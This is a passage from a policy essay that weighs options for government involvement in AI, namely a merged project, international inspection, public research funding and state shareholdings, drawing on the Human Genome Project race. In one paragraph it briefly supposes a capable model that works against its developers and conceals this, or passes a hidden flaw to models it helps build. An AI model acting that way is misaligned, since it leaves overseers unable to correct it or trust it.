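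His main argument is that a single project far ahead of everyone else would have time to stop and fix a safety problem, because even a small competitor that ignored safety altogether couldn't catch up. Today several companies have similar abilities, so any of them that stops may lose its place. Combining the companies would also let the best security and safety engineers, wherever they are employed now, work on the most capable system.

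The most serious objection is that whoever controlled such a project could have enormous power. Brundage accepts this. He wants to keep the technology in one place but spread decisions among governments and the public, with randomly chosen people making some of them. He also worries that a country with a secret project could use its vote to slow everyone else down. He isn't sure his plan is the right one, and admits it could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy.

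The talks of December 1999 count against a voluntary merger, because they collapsed over who would control the result. But governments can offer AI companies more than the consortium could offer Celera. Brundage mentions electricity, physical security and protection from harsher regulation. The fly agreement suggests that governments should attach written conditions to such offers from the start. A merger would also remove an independent check. Because Celera and the consortium each produced a human genome, scientists could compare the two and look for mistakes. A merged AI project would have to create such a check deliberately, for example by having separate teams test each other's models.

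The third position is often called an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar authority to inspect and test AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Inspection costs far less than building frontier models, and it applies to every company instead of adding another competitor. It also addresses danger directly, which a public competitor may not.

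But inspectors can miss what people hide from them. Iraq accepted nuclear inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI may be harder to track than uranium because a finished model is a file that someone can copy, though inspectors could count large collections of chips. Brundage lists another unsolved problem, which is how outsiders can verify that a system is safe without making it easier to steal.

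Inspection also wouldn't make models cheaper or more widely available. Goodson dismissed Britain's testing institute partly for this reason, but his comparison with checking Celera's data is unfair to inspectors, because an AI model might be used to attack a hospital, a kind of harm that a mistake in Celera's database couldn't cause. The genome race supports one part of the case for regulation. Celera broke its promise to release data quarterly, which nobody could enforce, but kept its promise about the fruit fly genome, which was backed by a funder's rules and a determined scientist.

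Supporters of the fourth position want governments to pay for useful work that companies have little reason to do. This might include medical data in languages with few speakers, tests of how models behave in real hospitals, or safety research that every company could use. Such projects can succeed on modest budgets, and they don't require a government to predict how capable the leading models will be in two years.

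The weakness is that the companies still decide what to build and who can use it. They may also benefit most from the public work, since they have the computing power to use it. And a company's interests can change, as Celera's did with the mouse genome. A government should therefore choose work that would still be useful even if a company later did it too. Public tests meet this condition, because customers have good reason to want test results that don't come from the seller.

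A country can combine these positions. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests private models and does safety research. A country could add a small team that builds models to keep its inspectors competent, without trying to beat OpenAI. A full merger is harder to combine with a public rival, because the merger is meant to reduce the number of frontier projects.

### Owning shares instead

In 2026 Americans have also been debating whether the public should own part of the AI companies. The federal government set a recent precedent in August 2025, when it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, without a seat on its board.

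Government ownership of shares in AI companies would do more than a public laboratory to spread the wealth from AI, which is one of Goodson's main concerns. A 10% stake in a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in October 2025, would be worth $50 billion. The government could use dividends or sales of the shares to help people who lose their jobs, without having to train a model.

Owning part of a company doesn't necessarily bring control of it, though. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta with only about an eighth of its shares, so a large outside investor can't overrule him. Venter's nonprofit institute had options on Celera shares, but there is no sign that the options gave the institute any say over the company's data.

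A government shareholder would also have a conflict of interest. On 14 March 2000 Clinton and Blair publicly praised the scientists who were releasing raw human sequence and encouraged others to do the same. Shares in Celera and other biotechnology companies fell sharply. The two leaders hadn't intended this, but it cost their treasuries nothing. A government with a $50 billion stake in OpenAI would lose $10 billion on paper if a new safety rule or a free public model cut the company's value by a fifth. It could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund or by owning small stakes in many companies, but it would then have even less influence over any one of them.

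### Whether another competitor makes AI more dangerous

The usual safety objection to a public AI competitor is that it would speed up a race that is already too fast. In the genome race, haste mainly threatened the quality of the sequence. Maynard Olson had long feared that if scientists accepted a rough version, nobody would ever finish it. His fear was reasonable, because finishing was slow and brought less glory than producing the draft.

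The consortium avoided this by keeping its original accuracy standard as the final goal. Its maps also showed roughly where the gaps were. While most of the consortium raced to produce the draft, a smaller group finished chromosome 22 and published it in December 1999, with 11 gaps that it couldn't close. Patrinos has called the quality of the old genome "pretty poor" by today's standards. But errors in the sequence could be corrected in the database, and until then they were mostly a nuisance to researchers.

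Developers can repair many AI mistakes too. If a closed model gives bad medical advice, its developer can change it or switch it off. Some mistakes would be much harder to undo. A company in a hurry might neglect security and let someone steal a dangerous model's weights, and it could never get the stolen copy back. It might release a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital before anyone notices the problem. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to models it helps to build. If a highly capable model worked against its developers' wishes and concealed this, they might not get a chance to correct it, though people disagree about how likely that is.

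However, a new competitor doesn't always add to the pressure to release quickly. Suppose the leading laboratory is four months ahead of the next one. It can spend three extra months testing a model and still release first. If a public project appeared two months behind the leader, the leader would lose its position by taking those three months. A public project six months behind would make no difference, because the leader would already have a closer competitor. The public projects most likely to force down prices at the frontier are therefore also the most likely to shorten testing.

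One more AI laboratory would probably have a smaller effect than Celera did, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already racing, whereas the Human Genome Project had no serious competitor before Celera. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a simple mathematical model of an AI race, found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's progress. The last finding is a concern for a public project that publishes its experiments as it goes, though the model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything, which may not be true of AI.

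Supporters of a public laboratory reply that it could make the race safer. Without shareholders to satisfy, it could test its models for longer and publish the results, and customers might start to expect the same from companies. The Bermuda Principles spread in a similar way. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe how the NIH wrote rapid data sharing into many later grants and other funders adopted their own policies. But those funders were setting rules for scientists who wanted their money. Celera didn't need that money to sequence the human genome, and it never adopted the principles for that work.

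The public consortium was impatient too. Its leaders had good reasons to hurry, and a minister who had spent billions on a national AI laboratory would also have good reason to want a model before the next election. A public project would therefore need testing rules that its funders couldn't easily waive.

A public AI project might do more for safety by helping to negotiate a truce between private laboratories than by competing with them. Collins and Venter could agree on a tie because what counted as a draft genome was largely up to them. AI has no finish line, but laboratories could agree on tests that every new model must pass before release. Each would want proof that the others were running the tests properly, so even a government with its own frontier laboratory would need inspectors.
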